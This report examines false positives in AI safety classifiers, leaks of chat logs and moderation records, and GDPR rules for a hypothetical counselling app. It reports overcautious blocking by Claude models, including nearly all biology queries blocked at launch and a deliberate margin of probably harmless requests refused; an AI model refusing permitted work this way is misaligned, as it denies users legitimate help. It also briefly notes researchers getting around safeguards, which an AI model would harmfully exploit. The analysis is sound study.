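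Human reviewers can correct these mistakes, but only by reading the messages. Reading 5,090 messages a day at a minute each would take about 85 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of ten or eleven people. In a full shift, each reviewer would read 480 messages and find eight or nine from someone in danger.

Each user's risk of a false flag also grows with use. If errors fell at random, someone who sent 200 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag at the higher rate and about a 10% chance at the lower one. But someone who writes about a funeral is probably more likely to set off a self-harm classifier than someone who asks about sleep, so a grieving user's risk would be higher than these figures.

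OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same as the rate of danger in the counselling example. Even a very accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives because a system that flagged fewer conversations would miss too many people at risk.

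OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, five times the rate in the example. At that rate, about 8% of the counselling app's flags would be correct with the weaker classifier and 47% with the better one. A counselling app would presumably receive a higher share of such messages than a general chatbot. If they made up 1% of its traffic, about two-thirds of even the weaker classifier's flags would be correct. However, signs of suicidal thoughts do not always mean immediate danger, so a smaller share of flags would be correct if the app were meant to find only emergencies.

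OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) gives ChatGPT's audience as 800 million weekly users, so this would be about 1.2 million people a week. About 560,000 people (0.07%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though some may be in both groups. People tell ChatGPT very sensitive things, and a system that detected these signs well could help many of them.

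These estimates depend on a detection system that makes mistakes, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless messages would count about as many suicidal messages as OpenAI estimates, even if nobody had written any, unless OpenAI corrected for the errors. The figures are therefore a rough guide to how much distress there is and can't be read as a count of people at risk.

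### What the published rates measure

The lowest published rates come from Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for a newer system, measured by running it on real traffic without letting it affect the answers.

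Neither number is strictly a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged requests may have been real attempts to get help with weapons. Such attempts are presumably rare, so most of the flags were probably false. Self-harm is harder to screen for, because many people write about death without being in danger, while few ask a chatbot about nerve agents. Errors also add up across categories. If a service scored 13 categories, as OpenAI's moderation model does, and wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless messages in each, it could flag up to 0.65% of them in total.

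A company can also make its flag rate as low as it likes by raising the threshold, so the rate is little use for judging a classifier unless the company also reports how well the classifier stops attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set some of their experimental classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and tested how many attacks still got through. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and no attack drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

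The effect on privacy also depends on what a company counts as a flag. In one version of the system, a small classifier checked everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger, more accurate one. For the counselling app, this would mean a second automated check on 100,000 messages a day. If only the second classifier's flags led to storage or human review, the first one's mistakes would affect users' privacy little. But if the app stored everything the first classifier passed on, it would keep 100,000 messages a day, nearly all of them harmless.

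Anthropic's strongest public models have much higher rates. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. When a classifier intervenes, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user is told. Some interventions are mistakes, and others are intended, such as redirecting a request to write an exploit. The announcement does not separate the two, so 5% is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken intervention.

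Many of the false positives result from deliberate caution. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, it added a classifier to stop a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get around the safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

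Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. A request that was off limits in August could be acceptable in September even if the classifier became no more accurate. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that any test score taken with the classifiers running can become outdated, since Anthropic can retune them at any time.

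Account bans are a poorer guide still. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | |
| Appeals | 398,000 | 3.5% of bans |
| Appeals that succeeded | 42,000 | 10.6% of appeals |

The successful appeals amount to only 0.4% of bans, but the share of bans that were mistaken may be higher, because some people whom Anthropic banned by mistake will use another chatbot instead of appealing. Few people who run thousands of fake accounts will appeal either. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. Some of the successful appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

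The number of accounts Anthropic bans doesn't measure how many conversations it flags. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it does not serve, and it can warn a user without closing the account.

The same page comes closer to a useful figure on child abuse. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house in those six months, of which 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. If the company also published the total number of images this classifier flagged, outsiders could work out how often its flags were correct.

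Flags can be wrong even when the flag rate is very low. When Anthropic reviewed its contractors' chats, for example, it found no concerning misuse in any of the 62 flagged transcripts.

### Errors by language and topic

An average rate can hide large differences between groups of users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages on hateful statements and similar-looking harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

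Classifiers can also flag some dialects of English more often than others. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. If a tenth of the counselling app's users wrote in a dialect with twice the usual false-positive rate, they would receive about 18% of the false flags.

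The systems seem to rely too much on particular words. In another study that Sabadin and colleagues describe, four hate-speech models were tested on harmless sentences in which people used a slur about their own group with pride or affection. The models classified only about 18% to 40% of these correctly, but were almost perfect on harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but very little friendly use of slurs.

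A classifier can also appear fair to speakers of a language because it works poorly in that language. If it rarely flags anything in Arabic, Arabic speakers will have few false positives, but it will also miss the ones who need help. The counselling app would need to measure both kinds of error in every language its users write in, and check whether the classifier reacts to a dialect or just to unfamiliar spelling. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of the filters on image generators, tested for this by adding random typos to standard English prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. It then compared how the filters responded.

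These tests mostly covered hate speech, so they can't show how large the gaps are for self-harm or fraud in chatbot conversations. The same difficulty probably arises there, since people express despair differently in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues give an example from child protection, the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An adult stranger might send this to a 13-year-old, but so might an older brother planning a surprise present. To tell the two apart, a classifier needs the rest of the conversation and some idea of who is writing.

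Errors also vary by topic. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). These included questions about lab results and symptoms, which are among the more private things people ask a chatbot. In August, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests. The company gave no starting rate, so the number of remaining interventions is unknown.

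Virologists, toxicologists and people who design molecules still get the less capable model. Anthropic argues that harmless and dangerous work in these fields can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom that cause a sharp drop in blood pressure. A classifier given only the request for the toxin could reasonably have flagged it.

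### Worry and self-censorship

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes behaviour dates from 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after the revelations. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017) found that Google searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

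The great strength of both studies is that they measured what people did. But the revelations reached everyone at once, so the researchers could not compare people who knew about the surveillance with similar people who did not, and other news may explain part of the change. People may also fear a government more than a chatbot company's reviewers, though a conversation with a counselling app reveals much more than a search does.

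Research on chatbot users has mostly recorded attitudes, which may not match what people tell a chatbot. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey using hypothetical situations, 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They were also unwilling to have it used to improve their experience elsewhere online, especially on social media.

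For *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) studied what people say unprompted, using about 2.5 million posts written between December 2022 and July 2024 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They trained a classifier to find posts about security or privacy. The classifier identified 30,240 such posts, or 1.2% of the total. Of these, 43.7% concerned what data the companies collect and why, 22.5% how they use it, and 9.5% how long they keep it.

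The 1.2% figure has the same weakness as a safety flag. Ali and colleagues developed the classifier on a sample in which 17.4% of posts were about security or privacy, but such posts are much rarer in the forum as a whole, so a larger share of the posts it identified there may be false positives. A low percentage also would not show that users don't care about security or privacy, since people mostly visit the forum to talk about other things.

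The posts describe different reactions to the same worry. Some people said they changed their settings or limited what they shared. Others thought the convenience was worth the risk, or had given up on keeping their data private. This is some evidence of self-censorship, but it comes from people's own accounts, and the researchers did not see their conversations with ChatGPT.

*Disclose with Care* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. In its experiment, a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic. Afterwards, one group could not change the transcript, a second could edit it freely, and a third could edit it with help from an AI. The AI-aided editing reduced the amount of personally identifying information people disclosed, without making the interviews less useful to the researchers.

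The experiment suggests that people tell a chatbot more than they need to, and that some will remove the extra information when they get help editing. Oversharing was common even though the participants presumably knew that researchers would use their answers. That counts against the idea that people go silent whenever they know a human will read their words. But the experiment varied the editing tools, not the monitoring, so it can't show how people would react to learning that a company might flag and store what they write.

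False flags can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. This is one businessman's account, and his customers may have been more annoyed by the interruptions than worried about their privacy.

OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week still write about suicide on a service that screens them, but the estimate doesn't measure how many others decided not to. This self-censorship affects safety as well as privacy. If half of the counselling app's users in danger stopped writing about it for fear that someone would read their messages, the weaker classifier would find 45 of them a day instead of 90. It would still produce about 5,000 false flags, so less than 1% of its flags would be correct.

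An app could test whether monitoring changes what people say by showing a prominent notice about human review to a random half of its new users. It could then compare how often each group's messages scored highly for self-harm, without anyone reading them. This would be hard to do ethically, because the notice might deter someone who needed help, and hiding the possibility of review from the other half would be worse.

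## What has gone wrong with stored conversations and moderation records?

The largest known exposures of chatbot conversations seem to have involved ordinary chat logs, which apps keep so that users can return to old conversations. Public leaks of moderation records, meaning flags and the text or images that a company saved because of them, are much rarer, and the best-documented one comes from an American school district. Intruders have also stolen other safety data, such as identity documents that people submitted to prove their age. These three kinds of data need different protection. Deleting flagged text sooner, for example, would not protect a company's ordinary chat logs.

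### Flagged students in Vancouver

Roughly 1,500 American school districts use software from Gaggle Safety Management to monitor about 6 million students. The software scans what students write or search for on school laptops at any hour, and on their own devices when they log into a school account. When it detects signs of bullying, self-harm or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. If they think the problem may be serious, the company alerts the school. It phones if the danger looks imminent, and may ask the police to check on the student if nobody answers.

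Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, what kinds of writing set off these alerts. Officials replied with links to the saved screenshots, not realising that no password protected them. The reporters received almost 3,500 student documents with the names left in (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*). Students had written about depression, addiction and eating disorders, and some screenshots showed role-play with AI chatbots. At least six students may have been outed to school officials as gay or transgender.

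These were moderation records in the strict sense, because Gaggle had saved each one after its software flagged it. More than 1,000 documents were flagged for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Many of the alerts were serious, but others were false positives, such as an essay about the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends. Gaggle's reviewers look at a screenshot before the school hears about it, so a person had presumably failed to catch these mistakes too.

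The district apologised. Gaggle changed its system so that after 72 hours only people logged into a Gaggle account can open a screenshot, a feature it said it was already introducing. It leaves the links open until then because school staff often get alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. That is reasonable for a new suicide threat, but a link forwarded to the wrong person will still work for three days. The change also limits who can see old screenshots but does not delete them.

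Even without a leak, school staff learned a great deal about students from the monitoring. Alerts flagged nearly 2,200 Vancouver students, about a tenth of the district's enrolment, in the year to October 2024. In Durham, North Carolina, a campaigner told the school board that a self-harm alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023.

Gaggle's effect on safety is unclear. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from this kind of monitoring. A Vancouver counsellor called Gaggle good for catching suicide and self-harm, but said students get around it once they know it flags them. One student in Oklahoma told the reporters that she had stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Her account of self-censorship is more direct than most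 of the evidence about chatbots, but it comes from one teenager. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, roughly the cost of employing one more counsellor.

### Open databases

In early 2026 an independent security researcher found that Chat & Ask AI, an app that claims more than 50 million users, had left its message database open. The researcher claimed to have reached 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). The exposed files contained users' entire chat histories, their settings and the models they had used. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* attributes the leak to a mistake in how the app had set up Google Firebase, a platform for building mobile apps. People had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly and how to make methamphetamine.

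A safety classifier might well have flagged those questions, but the app held them because it stored everything. Chat & Ask AI has no models of its own and passes messages to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, much as the hypothetical counselling app might. Those companies' retention rules did not affect the copy the app kept. If the counselling app left its message history open in the same way, zero data retention at its AI provider would not protect it.

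In January 2026, security researchers found that the AI toy company Bondu had left more than 50,000 logs of children's conversations on a web portal that anyone with a Gmail account could enter, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). The company then secured the portal.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported an open storage folder belonging to the AI company 302.ai. The folder held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Some of the logs came from customer support for sex dolls. The people who wrote those messages had presumably contacted a shop and may never have heard of 302.ai.

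Cybernews did not confirm that anyone had used the 302.ai files maliciously. That is only mildly reassuring, because a researcher who finds an open database usually can't tell who found it earlier.

### Break-ins at safety vendors

Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, let users appeal its decision about their age by sending a photo of an official identity document. Between 20 and 22 September 2025, an intruder got into its customer service platform through a vendor's compromised device, according to Discord's *Notice of Data Incident*. The intruder wanted a ransom. About 70,000 users may have had their identity photos exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The intruder could also reach names, contact details and messages users had sent to the support and safety teams.

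The scale of the breach and who was to blame are in dispute. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million identity photos. Discord blamed its contractor 5CA. According to Gülen (2025), in *Discord and 5CA can’t agree on who leaked 70,000 government ID photos*, 5CA denied that its systems had been hacked and that it had handled any identity documents for Discord. Discord cut off the contractor's access, told the police and regulators, and offered affected people a year of credit monitoring.

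Discord held the identity photos to check ages, not because a classifier had flagged anything, so they were safety data but not moderation records. Some messages to the safety team may have been closer to moderation records, if users were reporting abuse or contesting a penalty.

Discord later tested a different age-check vendor, Persona, which could store what people submitted for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). Under that limit, an intruder with two days' access could take about nine days' worth of documents. Discord didn't say in its statements how long it had kept the photos that the intruder reached in 2025, so it is hard to say how much the limit would have helped.

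Much older records leaked from P3 Global Intel, which runs tip lines for police forces and schools. In March 2026 a hacker claimed to have stolen 93 gigabytes of its data, including more than 8 million confidential tips (Satter, *Hacker says they compromised millions of confidential police tips*, 2026). The records dated from 1987 to 2025, according to Malwarebytes' *Hackers claim to have accessed data tied to millions of crime tipsters* (2026). People wrote these reports, not classifiers, so they too are a different kind of safety data. But they cover subjects close to those a self-harm classifier looks for. Bullying and suicide came up most often in an analysis for Straight Arrow News' *Sandy Hook Promise and others use anonymous tips to prevent school shootings*.

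One tip from 2003 named a child whom a babysitter had allegedly molested. The website DataBreaches.net searched for her unusual name and quickly found her social media profile and the same address the tip gave, where she apparently still lived. Few people outside a court could have needed her name and address in 2026, whatever use the police had for the tip when it came in.

The hackers offered to sell the data for $10,000. About a month after the first reports, the head of a school cybersecurity group complained that victims were still uninformed. P3's parent company, Navigate360, hired outside investigators. Two American senators, Hassan and Banks (2026), asked the company how the hacker had got in, how many people were affected and whether the tips had ever really been anonymous. They also passed on education experts' warning that students who can't count on anonymity may stop reporting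 danger. If that happens, the breach will have damaged the safety system as well as people's privacy.

### Moderation vendors in 2026

In 2026, the closest incident to a known theft of moderation records was the break-in at Telus Digital, a Canadian company that sells content moderation, customer support and AI data processing. It became public on 12 March, according to ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026). The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken up to a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data, and told CyberInsider that this included data from the content moderation systems that client companies use. According to the same report, the group had demanded $65 million and Telus had not engaged with it.

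Outsiders have confirmed much less than the hackers claimed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the hackers gave samples to Reuters, which found personal information from at least two dozen business customers and recordings of calls, and to the news site BleepingComputer, which found call-centre records. This is good evidence that the group took support records, but only the group itself says it took moderation data. Telus confirmed that someone had entered a limited number of its systems, and the company promised to notify affected customers.

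The hackers said they got in using passwords to Telus's cloud storage that they had found in data stolen the year before from another company, Salesloft. If so, anyone whose flagged message was stored at Telus would have depended on the security of two companies they had not chosen.

Few other public incidents in 2026 involve flagged conversations or the vendors that handle them. AI providers may guard these records better than apps guard their chat histories, and there are certainly fewer flagged records to lose. But the short list is weak evidence that the records are safe, because people rarely learn that a classifier has flagged them and so would have no reason to suspect a leak. A company can also announce that it has lost "conversations" without mentioning that some came from a store of flagged ones.

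### The New York Times and OpenAI's chat logs

Even a provider with perfectly secure servers can have to hand over conversations to strangers. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its journalism in AI models. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order and regained the ability to delete them later that year, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, which is one party's account of the case. The order affected people who had nothing to do with the dispute, some of whom had deleted conversations because of what they had written in them.

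The newspaper also wanted to read users' conversations. According to OpenAI, the newspaper asked for 1.4 billion of them in May 2025 and later for 20 million, hoping to find people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. The 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded chats from business, education and API customers, so organisations with contracts again had better protection than consumers.

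OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, given the safeguards, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI removed or masked personal details before handing over the sample, and it limits what the newspaper's side can copy or print.

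Those safeguards make this disclosure much less harmful than a hack. The readers are identifiable, work under a judge's supervision and have no obvious interest in anyone's private life. The court was also weighing a real need, because a search designed by OpenAI might have missed evidence against the company. But masking names doesn't fully protect people, because what they write can still identify them.

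The demands have since grown. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output. The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles. Such demands also affect users of other providers. Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in a different lawsuit, and OpenAI complains that both Wang and the New York Times relied on that agreement.

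All of these were ordinary chat logs, but a court could demand an abuse-monitoring log in the same way.

### Contractors who read chats

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. OpenAI wanted to improve the model, for instance by making it less inclined to flatter people. This work is separate from OpenAI's review of chats flagged by its safety systems, so the contractors were reading ordinary chat logs.

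The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs each conversation through a model meant to remove personal information, though the company says it can miss unusual identifiers. The contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier ChatGPT conversations, which can include where the person lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. It does this for users who have switched the setting on, after removing account identifiers. Few users are likely to know any of this. Christakis cites a study by Julia Ive and colleagues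 in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of chatbots' privacy risks.

Review for improvement and review for safety are separate in principle, but a conversation can pass from one to the other. OpenAI instructs the contractors to escalate anything that raises a safety concern, so a chat that no classifier has flagged can still reach a safety team if a contractor happens to be given it to rate.

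The contract workers who read Meta's chatbot conversations in 2025 routinely saw identifying details. This kind of review is older than chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contractors had listened to Xbox recordings, which often picked up children's voices because the microphone had switched on by accident.

The contractors in these reports read what their employers gave them. None of the reports centres on a worker who broke the rules by looking up a friend or selling a transcript, so disciplining individual workers would have changed little. The companies could have sent the contractors less material, or told users more plainly that contractors would read it.

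### Do the cases share a pattern?

Few of the cases fit all three parts of a natural suspicion about safety screening: that it gathers sensitive data, places it with a company the user never chose, and keeps it after the check is over.

| Case | What got out | Collected for safety? | Held by a party the person never chose? | Kept after the check was over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver schools | Moderation records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
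| P3 tip lines | Other safety data | Yes | Yes, for most people | Yes, some for decades |
| Discord | Other safety data | Yes | Disputed | Unknown |
| Telus Digital | Support records; moderation records unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unknown |
| Chat & Ask AI | Ordinary chat logs | No | No | No check involved |
| Bondu | Ordinary chat logs | No | No, though parents chose it | No check involved |
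| 302.ai | Ordinary chat logs | No | Probably, for some | No check involved |
| New York Times case | Ordinary chat logs | No | No, but opposing lawyers received them | No check involved |
| OpenAI and Meta contractors | Ordinary chat logs | No | Contractors, yes | No check involved |

Only the Vancouver and P3 cases clearly fit, because students in Vancouver did not choose Gaggle and children named in tips did not choose P3. Discord may also fit, depending on whether 5CA held the photos and how long anyone needed them. Chat & Ask AI, by far the largest exposure of conversations here, does not fit, because its users chose the app and it kept their messages as ordinary chat history.

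The most likely source of a large leak from the counselling app is therefore probably its own message history, and keeping flags for a shorter time would not change that. But leaked flagged messages are much more dangerous than ordinary ones, because a blackmailer would have far fewer messages to search for people in danger. A thief who took 30 days of all messages would have 30 million, of which about one in 10,000 came from someone in real danger. If the app used the better of the two classifiers described earlier, a thief who took only the flagged messages would have about 17,700, of which roughly one in seven came from such a person.

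## What does European and British data-protection law require?

European and British data-protection law allows the counselling app to screen messages, but the app must separately justify each thing it does with them, such as scoring them, storing them, showing them to a reviewer or sending them abroad. The main difficulty is that many of the messages contain health information, which the law protects more strictly than most other personal data.

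The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU and amended it in 2025. Both cover information about identifiable people and can bind a company based elsewhere if it offers its service to people in the EU or Britain. For the most serious breaches, EU regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

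### Who is responsible for the screening?

Most duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The counselling app chose to screen its users, picked the classifier and decides what happens after a flag, so it is the controller. A moderation company that returns scores and does nothing else with the text is the app's processor.

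Under Article 28, a processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the moderation company trained its next classifier on the app's messages for its own benefit, it would need its own legal justification and would normally have to tell the users. The app would also have to justify sharing the messages for that purpose, which would be difficult when they are about grief and drinking.

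Abuse monitoring is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the contract that has governed business customers' personal data since January 2026, describes OpenAI as a processor that uses the data only to deliver its services. The addendum also counts the whole service agreement as part of the customer's instructions. On that reading, OpenAI is following the customer's instructions when it logs messages for up to 30 days to look for misuse.

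But OpenAI decides what counts as misuse and how long the log normally lasts. Under its Safety Retention arrangement, it can also start storing a customer's flagged traffic to investigate. Regulators look at who makes such decisions, whatever the contract calls the parties. They could well treat OpenAI as a controller for this monitoring, especially when the customer is under suspicion, since few customers would instruct a supplier to investigate them.

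### Which lawful basis fits?

Article 6 of the GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of six grounds, such as consent, a legal obligation or the company's "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree on common guidance, published a draft of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in 2025. The draft called legitimate interests the most suitable ground when a company voluntarily looks for illegal content. The board adopted the final version on 17 September 2026.

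These guidelines fit the counselling app only loosely. They concern the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks and hosting companies, and how far that law covers chatbots is unsettled. They also deal with illegal content, and telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is not illegal. Under the draft, the interest in finding illegal content was especially clear where the content could spread to the public, which normally can't happen in a private chat. The app would have to rely mainly on its interest in protecting the user herself.

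The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), dated 10 November, sets out three conditions that a company must meet to rely on legitimate interests. The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated, real and present. The company must need the data to pursue that interest. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

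The app should pass the first test if it states its purpose precisely. "Finding users at risk of suicide so that we can show them a helpline" is much better than "improving safety", which could cover almost anything.

The test of need is more demanding. The app fails it if a less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. Suppose a classifier on the app's own server finds 90 of the 100 people in danger each day, with no more false flags than the outside service. The app would struggle to justify sending a million messages a day to another company. If its own classifier found only 60, the outside service would be easier to defend. A small firm may never have run this comparison, but it must be able to show a regulator why it needs the outside service.

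In the final balancing, regulators consider how screening affects users, what users reasonably expect and what safeguards the company has added. They give heavy weight to the presence of children. A user is more likely to expect screening if she sees a plain notice before her first message than if she has to find it in the terms of service. In its draft, the EDPB also warned about false flags on large services. The app's weaker classifier produces 5,000 false flags a day. The harm is small if each one only displays a helpline number, but the app needs a much stronger justification if each one sends a conversation to a reviewer.

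Users also have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The app could probably keep checking an objecting user's messages for suicide risk, but the company would find it harder to justify storing her messages for a year to improve the classifier.

The consultation on the DSA guidelines drew 33 responses, more than half from companies and business associations (EDPB, 2026). The draft said that companies looking for illegal content should avoid using personal data as far as possible. In the final version, the board acknowledged that they often need it. EDRi (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the choice of legitimate interests as a legal basis because it makes platforms demonstrate that their screening is legal. But it wanted the board to repeat that platforms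 must still test whether the screening is necessary and proportionate.

### When may the app tell the police?

Reporting users to the police needs a separate justification. In a 2023 case about Meta, which the EDPB cited in its draft, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent or prosecute crime, because that purpose is unrelated to its business. A company can share the data when a law requires it to. Article 18 of the DSA, for example, requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. EU regulators have agreed on practical examples of such reports, according to the European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services adopts good practices*.

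The GDPR's preamble is more permissive about individual reports of possible crimes, so the app could probably report a user who described a plan to attack a named person. It could not use the same reasoning to send the police a daily list of users with high violence scores. The DSA's preamble also states that the Act provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible offences.

If a user has taken an overdose, the app can give her details to an ambulance service under a different ground in Article 6, which covers protecting someone's life.

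### What changes when the messages are about health?

Article 9 forbids using data about health, religion, sexual orientation and certain other matters unless an exception applies. The app needs an exception as well as its ground under Article 6. It can't avoid the rule by keeping only scores, since these also reveal something about a user's health. In the Meta case, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so even a mistaken flag is probably covered.

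The most likely exception is the user's explicit consent, which the app could request before the first message. But consent must be freely given, and users must be able to withdraw it. If the app turned away everyone who refused screening, a regulator might doubt that a person in crisis had a real choice. The app's operator could reply that it can't safely offer counselling without screening and that other help is available. The user also can't consent for her husband, whose drinking she may describe in detail.

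Another exception, for protecting life, applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It would cover someone unconscious after an overdose, but not routine screening of large numbers of messages.

A third exception covers "substantial public interest", if it has a basis in EU or national law. In its final DSA guidelines, the EDPB recognised content moderation as a substantial public interest. This was in the section on how hosting services handle reports of illegal content, so the exception may not cover a counselling app that looks for suicidal thoughts. Unless a national law covers the app's work, asking for explicit consent would be safer.

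One respondent to the consultation objected that applying Article 9 to sensitive data that companies find incidentally could make it harder to protect users. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a social network that scans holiday photos for illegal images and comes across a photo taken in a hospital, but much less so for a counselling app, which invites people to discuss their health.

Article 10 of the GDPR allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or when a law authorises it and provides safeguards. A fraud flag beside a user's name may fall under this rule.

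### How long may the app keep flagged messages?

Article 5 requires a company to use no more personal data than it needs for its purpose and to keep the data no longer than that purpose requires. It sets no fixed time limit, so the lawfulness of Anthropic's retention periods, two years for flagged text and seven for scores, depends on whether the company can explain why it needs them.

The counselling app could justify different retention periods for different purposes. An alert about suicide is useful for hours or days, so the app could delete the text soon after a reviewer has dealt with the alert. Cross-session detection could justify a longer period, though not always for the full text.

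Business customers may also have to justify a data-retention period that another company chose. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* described storage by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR. OpenAI's contract makes the customer responsible for choosing lawful retention settings, but OpenAI decides which customers can use the settings that store the least data.

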